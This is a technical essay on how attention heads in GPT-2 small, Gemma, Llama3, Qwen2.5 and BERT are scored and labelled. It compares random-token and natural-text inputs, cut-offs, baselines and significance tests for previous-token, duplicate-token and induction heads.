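Their heads learned an initial rotation for attending to tokens two or three places back, but not for attending to the previous token. For the previous token, the sum of cosines peaked at offset 0, and suppressing the current token's logit was enough to make the previous token's logit the highest. L2H2 in GPT-2 small does much the same, so previous-token heads in rotary models need not all follow the construction for Gemma. A head that works this way may also have trouble with repeated tokens, because the suppression depends on the token's content.

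### Matching a token with itself

Attention to the same token depends first on the tokens' content. Ignoring position, if *x* and *y* are the vectors of two tokens and *W* is the head's combined query and key weights, the logit between the tokens is $x^\top W y$, up to a constant factor. In a duplicate-token head, $x^\top W x$, the logit between a token and a copy of itself, must be larger than $x^\top W y$ for other tokens.

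Same-token heads also use position. If they matched only token identity, every copy would get the same logit, including the current token, and each token in the second half of a doubled block would divide its attention equally between itself and the earlier copy. In Yamagiwa and colleagues' measurements, L0H5 in GPT-2 small gives the earlier copy more than twice as much attention as the current token, which implies a logit difference of almost 0.9. L0H5 is in layer 0, where two copies of a token differ only in their position embeddings, so the difference must come from position. L0H1 favours the current token instead. The scores of these heads may therefore change with the distance between copies.

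L1H5 in GPT-2 small also responds to content, but each token attends to related tokens and not to itself or its other copies. For example, "cat" attends to "dog" and "horse", and "Monday" attends to "Tuesday". When the text contains no related token, L1H5 attends to BOS. This behaviour depends on the token embeddings and the layer-0 feed-forward network. Replacing the position embeddings or the output of the layer-0 attention heads with an average has almost no effect on it.

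The combined weights *W* show how a head can prefer relatives to copies. The symmetric part of *W* reproduces the behaviour by itself, so *W* can stand for that part here. With $\lambda_k$ for its eigenvalues and $p_k$ for the matching directions,

$$x^\top W x + y^\top W y - 2\,x^\top W y = \sum_k \lambda_k \big(p_k \cdot (x-y)\big)^2$$

If every eigenvalue were positive, the right-hand side could not be negative, and two tokens could not both match each other better than they match themselves. "Cat" and "dog" do this in L1H5, so *W* must have negative eigenvalues in directions where the two differ. An analysis of 64 eigenvalues found 33 negative ones. In a calculation that used token embeddings without running the whole model on text, setting the negative eigenvalues to zero restored the match between a token and itself and kept the groups of related tokens. Reversing their sign strengthened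 that match.

The same calculation would help determine whether L0H1 and L3H0 are collision detectors, which Wang and colleagues left unresolved. For L3H0, the token embeddings alone may not be enough, because three layers have already changed the vectors it reads.

In rotary models, the slow pairs are best suited to matching tokens at a distance. Over 100 tokens, the fastest pair turns almost 16 full circles, so its contribution depends heavily on the exact distance, while a pair rotating at 1/10,000 of a radian per token turns only 0.01 radians. Barbero and colleagues suspect that Gemma 7B relies on its slow pairs for content for this reason. But at the standard setting, even the slowest pair would complete about two circles over Llama 3's 128,000-token context. The researchers suggest this is why slowing the rotation further helped that model. A duplicate-token score measured on copies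 100 tokens apart may therefore be too high for copies tens of thousands of tokens apart.

### Which scores should carry over

A head whose queries and keys are almost the same for every token should keep its score on random tokens, because the tokens barely affect its logits. Gemma's L0H7 is the clearest example, and Cheng and colleagues found that most slash-dominant heads remain slash-dominant on random prompts. The score still depends on the text's length, so a fair comparison between random and natural text needs inputs of the same length.

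L4H11 is harder to predict because it depends on a chain of earlier heads, and token information can leak into the signals they use. Wang and colleagues' results show that the chain still works on repeated random tokens. But such sequences rarely contain identical neighbouring tokens, which are its known weakness. If each token is an independent draw from GPT-2's vocabulary, two neighbours are identical only about once in 50,000 pairs, while ordinary files can contain long runs of the same token, such as rows of dashes or blank lines. A random-token score could therefore overstate how well L4H11 works on those files. Scoring it on a sequence in which every token occurs twice in a row would measure the weakness directly.

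Cheng and colleagues expect heads to depend more on context in models that have no position encoding or that add fixed sinusoidal position vectors only at the input, but they did not test this. GPT-2 small also adds its position embeddings only at the input, and its head L4H11 performs worse on repeated tokens, which fits their expectation.

Heads that depend on particular content, such as the apostrophe head, duplicate-token heads and L1H5, should lose their usual patterns on independent random tokens, where that content is mostly missing. Doubling the block gives duplicate-token heads repeated tokens to match, but it doesn't supply the content that the apostrophe head depends on. L1H5 should have a duplicate-token score close to zero even on the doubled block, because it avoids the copies that the score counts.

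## How random tokens and natural text change which heads qualify

The same head can score very differently on natural text and random tokens. On natural text, the three strongest previous-token heads that Cheng and colleagues list for Llama3-8B-Instruct are L0H2, L14H26 and L1H20, in that order. On random tokens, all three score higher and their order reverses. Readers therefore need to know which input produced the scores to interpret a cut-off or ranking.

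### Five kinds of input

On natural text, a head can have a high mean weight at offset 1 because it attends one step back whatever the tokens are. It may also connect words or word pieces that often occur together, such as "New" and "York", a noun and the adjective before it, or the last two pieces of a long word. The score alone does not distinguish these cases, so researchers use artificial inputs to rule some of them out.

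| Input | What it keeps | What it removes | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent random tokens | positions and single tokens | word pairs, grammar, words of several tokens, nearly all repetition | previous-token and other fixed-offset scores |
| Repeated random sequence | the same, plus one copy of every token at a known distance | word pairs, grammar, words of several tokens | duplicate-token scores |
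| One token repeated | positions | every difference between tokens | testing whether position is enough by itself |
| Templates | grammar and the place of each word | most of the variety of real text | attention between two chosen words |
| Natural text | everything | nothing | measuring what a head does in ordinary use |

Random tokens break up word pairs, grammar and long words, so a high score at offset 1 cannot come from any of them. But this input is nothing like the text the model trained on, in either the order of its tokens or how often each one appears. Commas and short words like "the" make up much of ordinary English, but in a uniform draw they are as rare as any other token. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Cheng and colleagues drew 3 million random tokens from a vocabulary of 151,642, so a comma should have come up only about 20 times. This input will therefore hardly show whether a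 head responds strongly to commas.

Long random prompts also contain a little repetition. In 6,000 draws from that vocabulary, about 2% of the tokens have an earlier copy. These are too few to change a previous-token score much, and a duplicate-token score, which uses only their rows, would need many prompts.

Templates give a researcher more control over meaning. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence frames with slots for two names, a place and an object, and filled them from lists of 100 first names and 20 common words. Every filler is a single token, so changing the names doesn't move the other words. They also made a version that uses three different names instead of repeating one. They used it to replace the outputs of heads, but it would also make a good control for duplicate-token scores. Both versions have the same grammar and distances, so any extra attention from the repeated name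 to its earlier copy must be due to the match.

### Slash-dominant heads on random tokens

Cheng and colleagues rescored the slash-dominant heads that had passed their cut-off of 0.1 on the LongBench v2 prompts, using 500 prompts of 6,000 independent random tokens each. Prompts in both sets are the same length, so length cannot explain a difference in scores.

For each selected head, they divided the random-token score by the natural-text score. Scores on random tokens were generally higher or about the same, and most heads kept more than half of their original score. These are the three strongest previous-token heads in each model:

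| Model | Head | Natural text | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | L0H7 | 0.904 | 0.999 |
| Gemma-7B | L19H13 | 0.364 | 0.741 |
| Gemma-7B | L13H3 | 0.333 | 0.752 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | L0H2 | 0.560 | 0.656 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | L14H26 | 0.516 | 0.701 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | L1H20 | 0.333 | 0.749 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | L21H15 | 0.699 | 0.840 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | L13H13 | 0.664 | 0.904 |
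| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | L0H6 | 0.655 | 0.572 |

Eight of the nine scores are higher on random tokens than on natural text, and the average rises from 0.56 to 0.77. With the threshold of 0.5 that Clark and colleagues used for BERT, six of these heads would count as previous-token heads on natural text, and all nine would on random tokens.

The rise in scores on random tokens is strong evidence that these heads do not depend on word pairs or grammar, because their scores would fall sharply if they did. Scores are probably lower on natural text because it contains other things for the heads to attend to, although Cheng and colleagues did not test this.

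They conclude that slash-dominance is intrinsic to the model and not due to the meaning of the prompt. That is reasonable as a claim about where the stripe comes from, but the strength of the stripe clearly depends on the prompt. The score of L19H13 doubles when the text becomes random, even though its queries and keys are nearly the same for every token, with about 90% of their squared length along a single direction. Nearly uniform queries and keys therefore don't guarantee a stable score across inputs. They don't determine the score on natural text either, since L0H7 has similar shares but scores 0.904, compared with only 0.364 for L19H13.

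### A lower bar for random tokens

Cheng and colleagues say that a head generalises to a new kind of prompt if its score there passes the same cut-off, but they use a lower cut-off to conclude that most of the selected heads remain valid. The selected heads scored at least 0.1 on natural text, and most kept more than half of their score on random tokens, so most scored above 0.05.

How much this matters depends on the offset. All nine heads in the table above pass 0.1 easily on both inputs. At offset 4, only five heads qualified on natural text across the three models, and the scores for all of them are available:

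| Model | Head | Natural text | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | L0H1 | 0.101 | 0.072 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | L0H0 | 0.109 | 0.080 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | L1H0 | 0.174 | 0.205 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | L6H15 | 0.114 | 0.049 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | L1H17 | 0.107 | 0.098 |

On random tokens, only L1H0 would still qualify at a threshold of 0.1, and L6H15 just misses even the lower threshold. But all five heads keep their stripes at offset 4, scoring far above the 0.001 or so that a head would get by spreading its attention evenly over these prompts.

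Gemma's L0H1 also qualified at offsets 2 and 3. Its score rises from 0.302 to 0.352 at offset 2 and falls from 0.197 to 0.172 at offset 3. The scores at offsets 2, 3 and 4 add up to 0.600 on natural text and 0.596 on random tokens, so the head's total attention to these positions is nearly the same on both inputs but shifts slightly towards the nearer tokens. Because the cut-off applies to each offset separately, this small shift is enough for the head to lose a label.

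### Heads that nobody rescored

The larger gap in the evidence is that Cheng and colleagues computed random-token scores only for the heads they had already selected on natural text. Those heads, which passed the cut-off at offset 1, numbered 39 in Gemma, 50 in Llama3 and 86 in Qwen2.5. It is unclear how many of the other heads in these models would qualify on random tokens.

Quite a few heads could pass the 0.1 threshold only on random tokens. At offset 2, Llama3's L1H21 rises from 0.165 on natural text to 0.410 on random tokens, and Gemma's L2H2 rises from 0.127 to 0.298. A head that scored 0.05 on natural text and rose by a similar factor would pass 0.1 on random tokens, but it would not have been tested because heads were selected on natural text. Selecting heads on random tokens and rescoring them on natural text could make the same heads look much less stable, because many of the scores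 would fall.

Cheng and colleagues also give individual scores only for the strongest heads, at most three for each offset and model. At offset 1, nine heads have individual scores, and the other 166 selected heads are covered only by the overall spread of ratios. The heads just above the cut-off are the most likely to lose their label, and none of them is among those nine.

They also note that almost every head would count as slash-dominant at offsets below 10 if the cut-off were lowered to 0.001. They attribute this to the locality of language, meaning that nearby words tend to be relevant to each other. Locality probably contributes, but a head that spreads its attention evenly would pass this cut-off too. On a 6,000-token prompt, with the first four positions left out, such a head would score about 0.0012 at offset 1 and 0.0010 at offset 9. Scoring all heads on random tokens would separate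 the two explanations, because it would remove locality without changing the score for evenly spread attention.

They avoided offsets from 5 to 499 for a related reason. They argue that position and meaning both affect attention so much at these distances that natural text cannot isolate the positional part. Random tokens are not connected in meaning, so they would be an obvious way to look for stripes in this range. Cheng and colleagues did use random tokens for offsets between 500 and 5,000. They selected heads in Llama3 and Qwen2.5 with a cut-off of 0.001 on natural text, and again the scores on random tokens were generally comparable to those on natural text or higher.

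### A duplicate-token head that random tokens miss

Wang and colleagues identified three duplicate-token heads in GPT-2 small using template sentences, then tested them on repeated random sequences. L3H0 and L0H1 ranked near the top on the random tokens, but L0H10 did not.

Their result supports the label for L3H0 and L0H1, since random tokens contain no names or grammar that could guide attention. But a highly ranked head can still have a low score, as L0H1 did in Yamagiwa and colleagues' measurements.

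L0H10 failed the random-token test, but by one measure it contributes more than L3H0, one of the two heads that passed. Wang and colleagues measured how much each head contributes to predicting "Mary" instead of "John", using the gap between the model's output scores for the two names. The average gap was 0.60 with L0H1, L0H10 and L3H0 all removed from the circuit. Restoring L0H1 alone raised it to 1.90, L0H10 alone to 1.66, and L3H0 alone to 1.05.

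Wang and colleagues report that on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, L0H10 attends to earlier copies only of names. They also describe it as attending to duplicates within a short range. They formed these impressions by reading attention patterns and give no scores for them.

Both observations could explain the failure on random tokens. The tokens there were almost never names, and the copy was always 100 positions back, much further than in the templates. Separating the two explanations would take four inputs instead of one. Two would repeat a block of names, with periods of 10 and 100, and two would do the same with random tokens. The list of 100 first names that Wang and colleagues used is just long enough for the longer block. The possible explanations predict these duplicate-token scores:

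| What L0H10 needs | Names, period 10 | Names, period 100 | Random tokens, period 10 | Random tokens, period 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nearby copy | high | low | high | low |
| A repeated name | high | high | low | low |
| Both | high | low | low | low |

All three explanations predict a low score in the last column, the only one Wang and colleagues measured. Their test shows that L0H10 is not a general duplicate-token head, but it cannot identify the head's limits.

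Other heads in GPT-2 small also look different on web text. One study of all 144 heads using this kind of text looked at what each head writes rather than where it attends. It also identified L3H0 as a duplicate-token head and L4H11 as a previous-token head, but it described L4H7 as a weak and unusual duplicate-token head. Yamagiwa and colleagues called L4H7 an identity head because of its current-token score on repeated random sequences. The two studies used different methods as well as different inputs, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Measuring L4H7's current-token and duplicate-token scores on web text would help resolve the difference.

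### Heads that join pieces of words

Some heads attend to the previous token only when it belongs to the same word. Correia and colleagues' first-layer head does something close to this when the tokenizer has split a word, because it keeps almost all of its attention within the current word. Anthropic describes an early head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that, among other behaviours, attends from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". The same head attends from the second piece of a year to the first, such as from "776" to "1" when the tokenizer splits "1776".

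A word-joining head can pass as a previous-token head on natural text. Suppose it puts all its attention on the previous token when the current token continues a word, and on the BOS token otherwise. Its previous-token score is then the share of tokens that continue a word. If that share is 15%, the head scores 0.15 and passes Cheng and colleagues' cut-off. On a text full of chemical names, the share might be 40%, and the same head would score 0.40.

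Word endings and other fragments make up a fair share of any vocabulary, so random draws include them. The token "ability" may well appear, but almost never after "interpret". The effect on the score therefore depends on how the head works. If the head needs two pieces that fit together, its score on random tokens will drop to nearly zero. If it responds only to the lack of a space at the start of the current token, it will respond to every fragment as the continuation of a word, and its score could stay the same or even rise.

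A high score on random tokens rules out heads that recognise whole words, but not heads that respond to word fragments. A simple check for both on natural text is to average the attention weight at offset 1 separately over tokens that start a word and tokens that continue one. A true previous-token head should score about the same on both groups, while a word-joining head should score close to zero on tokens that start a word.

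Natural text can also make a word-joining head's role look broader than it is. In Anthropic's dataset examples, the head in Claude Haiku 3.5 appeared to join the pieces of every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tested the years one at a time in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986.

### The same token a thousand times

When an input repeats a single token, only position can distinguish one token from another. In GPT-2 small, this input is useful for isolating the position signals that early layers add, but it has two problems as a test for previous-token heads.

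The simpler one concerns heads that use the token to find the position. L2H2 in GPT-2 small, for example, relies on suppressing attention to any token that matches the current one. When all the tokens are the same, the suppression affects every position equally, so it no longer changes where the head attends. In the four-token example from the discussion of this head, the previous token's weight would fall from 0.61 to 0.24, and the current token would get 0.64. The head would look like a current-token head, even though it attends to the previous token on nearly all other text.

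The other problem is that a long run of one token can create attention sinks. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) found that in the middle layers of Llama 2, each "the" in a long run received about as much attention as the first token of a normal sentence, averaged over the heads of a layer.

They traced this to the way the model recognises the first token. In Llama 2, heads in the first attention layer tend to attend to tokens other than the current one. The first token can attend only to itself, which gives it a distinctive output. Certain neurons in an early feed-forward layer respond to that output by making the token's vector much longer than the others, and later layers then treat the position as a sink. In a long run of "the", nearly every token a head can attend to is another "the", so the first layer produces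 almost the same output as it would for a single "the" at the start of a text.

Yona and colleagues prove that this similarity becomes exact in the limit. If a fixed opening comes before a token repeated *n* times, the model's representation of the last copy approaches its representation of that token alone as *n* grows, because the opening gets a shrinking share of the attention. The proof covers position encodings that act only on queries and keys, such as RoPE, but not GPT-2, which adds position embeddings to the tokens' vectors. Yona and colleagues also set the responsible neurons to zero, which sharply reduced the length of the vectors for the first token and the repeated ones.

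Only a long run of one repeated token creates sinks. The reported lengths are 450 repeats for Llama 1 7B, 1,000 for Llama 2 7B, 1,200 for Mistral 7B and 4,000 for Llama 3 8B. Some tokens do not create sinks even when repeated, such as "Another", "bit" and "dust" in Llama 2. A row of 40 dashes in a document is therefore probably harmless in these models, but a diagnostic prompt that fills the context window with one token could distort the scores badly. A short run with several different tokens reduces the risk.

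A duplicate-token score is useless on a run of one repeated token, at any length. Every earlier token in the run is a copy of the current one, so a head that spread its attention evenly over a long run would score close to 1.

### When to trust ordinary text

Anthropic argues for studying heads on the full range of text that a model handles, because in its experience what a head does there rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. For example, earlier work had found that a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 attends to the correct answer in multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts on which the head was most active contained a multiple-choice question. The head seems to help with the more general task of finding something in the text that the model is about to mention again.

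The same argument applies to attention scores. A head can reach 0.9 on a repeated random sequence and still mostly do something else on ordinary text, where exact copies of long passages are rare. This is a good reason to compute the induction score on ordinary text, as Anthropic does, rather than on repeated random strings, as Olsson and colleagues did. The formula follows the same idea in both cases, but the score on random strings shows whether a head *can* follow a repeated pattern with no other clues, while the score on ordinary text shows how much it does so in practice, when grammar and meaning also affect where it attends.

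But a head's pattern can also be very hard to find in ordinary text. In the texts where another head in Claude Haiku 3.5 was most active, it attended between places and people for no obvious reason. The pattern became clear when the researchers wrote 185 sentences, each listing five cities and claiming that all of them are in one country, although one is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the correct ones.

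The researchers then returned to ordinary text with this rule in mind. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an apparently irrelevant "a" with a weight of 0.87. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight dropped to 0.08, and with Lusaka, Zambia's capital, to 0.10. The median for the other 51 African countries they tried was 0.27. An earlier head had written information about Zambia at the position of "a", which explains why the token itself looked irrelevant.

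Changing one word in a real passage combines some of the advantages of templates and natural text, and it would work for duplicate-token heads too. If a name occurs twice in a news article, one can replace the first occurrence with another name with the same number of tokens. If the head was responding to the match, its attention from the second occurrence to that position should then drop.

The best input depends on the purpose. A claim that a head attends one step back whatever the tokens are needs random tokens, because natural text offers too many other explanations. Measuring how much of the head's attention goes to the previous token when the model is in use requires natural text, preferably of more than one kind. Templates are most useful for testing an idea that came from elsewhere, since writing one requires knowing what to look for.

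### Scoring every head on both

Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues scored every head of a model on both random tokens and natural text. Doing so would take Cheng and colleagues little extra computation, because running a model on a random prompt already produces the attention patterns of all its heads.

The prompts in both sets should have the same length and begin with the same BOS token. It would also help to include the natural text with its tokens shuffled as a third input. Natural text and uniform random tokens differ in the order of the tokens and in how common each one is, and shuffling changes only the order. If a head's score rises on the shuffled text, the original order was lowering it. If the score rises only on uniform random tokens, the head was probably responding to common tokens such as commas.

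Shuffled text would also be useful for duplicate-token heads. It keeps all the repetition of ordinary writing but, unlike a repeated random sequence, puts the copies at random distances and usually after different tokens. Most of the repeated tokens are still very common ones, though, so names and other less common words would need separate scores.

For previous-token heads, the results on natural text and uniform random tokens would fall into four groups:

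| Natural text | Random tokens | Likely explanation | Example at a cut-off of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | the head mostly uses position | Gemma L0H7 (0.904 and 0.999) |
| low | high | the head uses position, but natural text draws its attention elsewhere | Gemma L19H13 (0.364 and 0.741) |
| high | low | the head depends on word pairs, grammar or pieces of words | none among the nine strongest heads |
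| low | low | not mainly a previous-token head on either input | most heads, probably |

Heads in the second row are the most likely to be missing from existing lists, since a study that selects on natural text with a high cut-off will leave them out. The third row would contain the word-joining heads that recognise whole words. Cheng and colleagues give individual scores only for the strongest heads, and a head that depends on particular words will seldom reach a very high average, so the empty cell in that row does not mean that such heads are rare.

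The fourth row would also contain heads like the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B, because apostrophes are uncommon in natural text and almost absent from uniform random tokens. Finding such a head requires looking at individual rows or averaging separately over each kind of previous token.

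## Turning a range of scores into labels

A head gets a label when someone decides its score is high enough. The four groups above depend on a cut-off of 0.5, and lowering it to 0.3 would move Gemma's L19H13 from the second group to the first. The choice matters even more in GPT-2 small, where the number of previous-token heads ranges from 1 to 69 depending on the rule.

### What each rule gives for GPT-2 small

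Yamagiwa and colleagues scored all 144 heads on 128 random blocks of 100 tokens, with each block followed by its copy. These are the ten highest scores of each kind. They gave the heads in bold the label at the top of the column.

| Rank | Duplicate-token | Previous-token | Induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **L0H5** 0.703 | **L4H11** 0.988 | **L5H1** 0.936 |
| 2 | **L3H0** 0.660 | **L3H7** 0.533 | **L5H5** 0.927 |
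| 3 | **L0H1** 0.133 | **L6H8** 0.490 | **L6H9** 0.925 |
| 4 | L7H1 0.045 | **L2H2** 0.485 | **L7H10** 0.914 |
| 5 | L5H10 0.042 | **L5H6** 0.422 | **L7H2** 0.849 |
| 6 | L7H2 0.039 | **L3H2** 0.408 | L10H1 0.474 |
| 7 | L1H11 0.030 | **L2H9** 0.362 | L9H9 0.458 |
| 8 | L8H1 0.026 | **L3H8** 0.344 | L9H6 0.437 |
| 9 | L7H7 0.025 | **L2H5** 0.339 | **L5H0** 0.425 |
| 10 | L9H0 0.023 | **L3H6** 0.330 | L10H7 0.367 |

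The next table compares eight ways of choosing previous-token heads. The count of 69 comes from a separate set of prompts, and the circuit comes from the template sentences about Mary and John. The other rows come from applying a rule to the scores above.

| Rule | Previous-token heads |
|---|---|
| The offset with the largest mean weight is 1 | 69 |
| Score of at least 0.1, as in Cheng and colleagues' work | at least 10 |
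| Ten highest scores, as Yamagiwa and colleagues chose | 10 |
| Score above 0.4, as in the ARENA course's sample code | 6 |
| Score above 0.5, the mark Clark and colleagues used for BERT | 2 (L4H11 and L3H7) |
| Membership of Wang and colleagues' circuit | 2 (L4H11 and L2H2) |
| Largest weight at offset 1 in at least 90% of rows, as Voita and colleagues required | at least 1 (L4H11) |
| Every head above the widest gap in the scores | 1 (L4H11) |

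L4H11 must pass the 90% rule because its mean score is 0.988. The previous token has the largest weight in any row where it gets more than half of the attention, and with that mean it can get half or less in at most 2.4% of rows. An average usually doesn't determine whether a head passes, and the other nine heads could pass or fail.

Two of the rules give two heads each, but not the same two. Wang and colleagues chose the heads in their circuit by their effects rather than by score. They looked for heads that affect the induction heads' keys at the token after the first "John", and found two with a clear effect, L2H2 and L4H11. With both removed from the circuit, the average gap between the model's output scores for "Mary" and "John" was 1.31. Restoring L4H11 alone raised it to 2.28, and restoring L2H2 alone raised it to 1.75. L3H7 attends to the previous token slightly more than L2H2 does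 on random tokens, but it is not in the circuit. A later version of the circuit, which Yamagiwa and colleagues used, also includes L2H9.

Choosing heads by their effect also requires a cut-off. For another group of heads in the same circuit, Wang and colleagues kept those that changed the result by more than 2%, a threshold they describe as arbitrary.

Even a "top two" rule doesn't always select the same heads. Wang and colleagues found that L4H11 and L2H2 had the two highest previous-token scores on repeated random tokens, but in the table above L2H2 is fourth, only 0.005 behind L6H8 in third place. The two groups drew tokens from different parts of the vocabulary, which might explain the change.

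### The largest diagonal

The rule that gives 69 heads uses no cut-off. It averages each diagonal of the attention pattern and labels the head by the diagonal with the highest average. This identifies the offset the head attends to most on average, even if the other offsets score almost as high.

A head could spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens and give none to the current one. On a text of 100 tokens, its mean weight would be 0.052 at offset 1, 0.043 at offset 2 and lower further back, because early rows have few earlier tokens and so put more weight on short offsets. The rule would label it a previous-token head, although about 95% of its attention goes elsewhere. Some of the 69 heads may attend to the previous token only slightly more than this.

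An attention sink can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.5 to the first position and 0.3 to the previous token in nearly every row. On 100 tokens, the diagonal at offset 99 contains only the weight from the last token to the first, so its average is 0.5 and the rule would label the head as attending 99 positions back. Leaving out the shortest diagonals avoids this, but it is unclear whether the count of 69 leaves them out.

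One ranking of GPT-2 small's heads compares each head's most-attended offset with its second by dividing the largest diagonal average by the second largest. The previous-token diagonal is the largest for both L3H3, where the ratio is about 2, and L4H11, where it is about 100. The accompanying text describes these ratios as comparing the previous token with "everything else combined", which would be a much stronger result. But a head that gives 0.2 of its attention to the previous token, 0.1 to the token before that and 0.7 to the rest of the text has a ratio of 2, even though everything else combined gets four times as much attention as the previous token.

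L3H3 may well be a head of this kind. Its previous-token score is not among the ten highest above, so it is at most 0.330 on those sequences, and all other tokens together get at least twice as much attention as the previous token. The two descriptions nearly agree for L4H11, because its score of 0.988 leaves only 0.012 for all other tokens.

### Gaps and top-ten lists

Yamagiwa and colleagues say that the top three duplicate-token heads score much higher than the rest, and that the previous-token and induction scores fall more gradually. Their numbers fit this description only roughly. The widest gap in the duplicate-token column comes after the second head, where the score falls from 0.660 to 0.133. The third head, L0H1, is much closer to the heads below it than to the two above.

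The previous-token scores fall gradually only after L4H11. From L3H7 down to L3H6, no step is larger than 0.063, so that range has no obvious cutoff. The induction scores have a clear drop after the fifth head, from 0.849 to 0.474.

A rule based on the widest gap would therefore label two duplicate-token heads, one previous-token head and five induction heads. Yamagiwa and colleagues labelled three, ten and six. They started from the labels in the later version of Wang and colleagues' circuit and changed them in two ways:

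- For duplicate-token heads they kept the number at three but replaced L0H10, which is not in the top ten, with L0H5, which has the highest score.
- For previous-token and induction heads they took the top ten and gave the label to every head that did not already have a different one.

All ten previous-token heads could be given the label, and seven of them had no label before. Four of the ten heads with the highest induction scores already belonged to groups that move or suppress names, and they kept those labels. So L5H0, with a score of 0.425, is labeled an induction head, while L10H1, L9H9 and L9H6 are not, although they score higher. L5H8 and L5H9, which the circuit lists as induction heads, lost that label because they were not in the top ten.

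Yamagiwa and colleagues used these labels to compare their measure of how strongly two heads are connected with an older one. They drew the 60 strongest links under each measure. Under their own measure, 42 of the links included at least one labelled head, compared with 20 under the older one. Twelve of the 36 labelled heads got their labels from the new scores, so a stricter labelling rule could change both counts.

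A wide gap between scores is a better reason for a cut-off than a round number, but choosing the widest gap always produces a cut-off, even when the scores form no natural groups. The gap can also depend on the input. Of the three strongest previous-token heads that Cheng and colleagues list for Llama3-8B-Instruct, the third is well behind the other two on natural text. On random tokens it becomes the strongest, and neighbouring scores are only about 0.05 apart. Before basing a label on a gap, it is worth checking that the gap remains when the input changes.

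### A cut-off needs a baseline

A fixed cut-off means different things on texts of different lengths. In a causal model, a head that spreads its attention evenly gives the previous token a weight of 1/*i* in row *i*. On *N* tokens its previous-token score is therefore

$$b_N = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=2}^{N}\frac{1}{i} \approx \frac{\ln N - 0.42}{N}$$

The approximation is good from about 100 tokens. The table compares this baseline with a cut-off of 0.1.

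| Tokens | Score of an evenly spread head | 0.1 as a multiple of that score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.159 | 0.6 |
| 31 | 0.101 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 0.042 | 2.4 |
| 200 | 0.025 | 4.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.0065 | 15 |
| 6,000 | 0.0014 | 72 |

Cheng and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.1 on 6,000 tokens, where that score is far above chance. On 100-token passages, the same cut-off would accept heads with only a mild preference for the previous token. On any text of up to 31 tokens, even a head that spreads its attention evenly passes. The shortest template sentences about Mary and John have around 16 tokens, so the cut-off would be useless for them.

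The head's attention to offset 1 is 72 times the chance level, but 90% of its attention still goes elsewhere, so the multiple alone doesn't make offset 1 its main target. The multiple indicates whether the preference is real, and the score measures how much of the head's attention it accounts for. A rescaled score, $(m_1 - b_N)/(1 - b_N)$, combines the two by setting evenly spread attention to 0 and a perfect head to 1. The correction is small and hardly matters on long texts. A raw score of 0.1 becomes 0.06 on 100 tokens and stays at 0.10 on 6,000.

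The duplicate-token column shows why a baseline alone isn't enough to assign labels. On those sequences, a head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.007. All ten heads score above that, but L9H0, in tenth place, gives the earlier copy only 2.3% of its attention, which is still more than three times the baseline. A cut-off set just above the baseline would put L9H0 in the same class as L0H5, which gives the earlier copy 70%.

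Evenly spread attention is also a low baseline, because trained heads tend to attend more to nearby tokens. A stricter baseline is the median score across the same model's heads on the same input. This shows whether a head stands out from the others, though it would miss a pattern that most heads share.

### Testing a score for significance

In *The heads hypothesis*, Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021) built the baseline into the score and added a statistical test. They objected that earlier studies of BERT used a different rule for each kind of head, and that nearly all relied on averages that a few unusual texts could inflate.

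For each role and each token, they define a "sieve", the set of tokens that a head with this role should attend to. For a local head, their example is every token within two positions, which makes five including the current one. They also use narrower sieves for tokens on one side only. The sieve bias is the average weight on the tokens in the sieve divided by the average weight on all tokens. Since each row sums to one, for row *i* of an *N*-token text this is

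$$\beta_i = \frac{N}{|S_i|}\sum_{j \in S_i} a_{ij}$$

where $S_i$ is the sieve. A head that spreads its attention evenly has a sieve bias of 1, whatever the length of the text or the size of the sieve.

They computed one sieve bias per text for 1,000 texts, separately for every head and role, in versions of BERT fine-tuned on four language tasks. The null hypothesis is that the head's true mean is 3 or less. They then calculated

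$$z = \frac{\bar\beta - 3}{s/\sqrt{1000}}$$

where $\bar\beta$ is the average over the texts and *s* is their standard deviation. If *z* is above about 1.64, the p-value is below 0.05 and the head gets the role. Using one value per text is a sensible choice, because the rows within a text are not independent of each other.

If a head's sieve bias has a standard deviation of 4 across texts, the head needs an average of at least 3.21 to pass the test. An average of 3.1 would pass a plain cut-off of 3 but fail the test. Pande and colleagues show a real head like this, with widely scattered, lopsided scores whose average is above 3 but not reliably so.

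The test does not determine the threshold. The researchers chose 3 because the mean of all their scores was about 2.8 and 3 is the next whole number, and they acknowledge that the choice is partly subjective. They also note that only 1.8% of the p-values fall between 0.05 and 0.95, so nearly every head clearly passes or clearly fails. This is weaker support for 3 than it seems. With 1,000 texts and a standard deviation of 4, only heads with an average between 2.79 and 3.21 can have p-values in that range. A threshold of 2 or 5 would have an equally narrow range of doubtful cases, so the clear results mostly reflect the number of texts.

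The test also uses only the mean, so a head that has a very high sieve bias on a third of texts and none on the others can pass by a wide margin. The share of texts on which the head exceeds 3 would better measure its consistency.

A fixed threshold is also much stricter on short texts than on long ones. If the sieve contains only the previous token, a sieve bias of 3 on a 128-token text requires a mean attention weight of 0.023. The 50% mark that Clark and colleagues used would correspond to a sieve bias of 64 on the same text. With a five-token sieve and a 15-token sentence, a head that puts all its attention inside the sieve reaches exactly 3 for most tokens.

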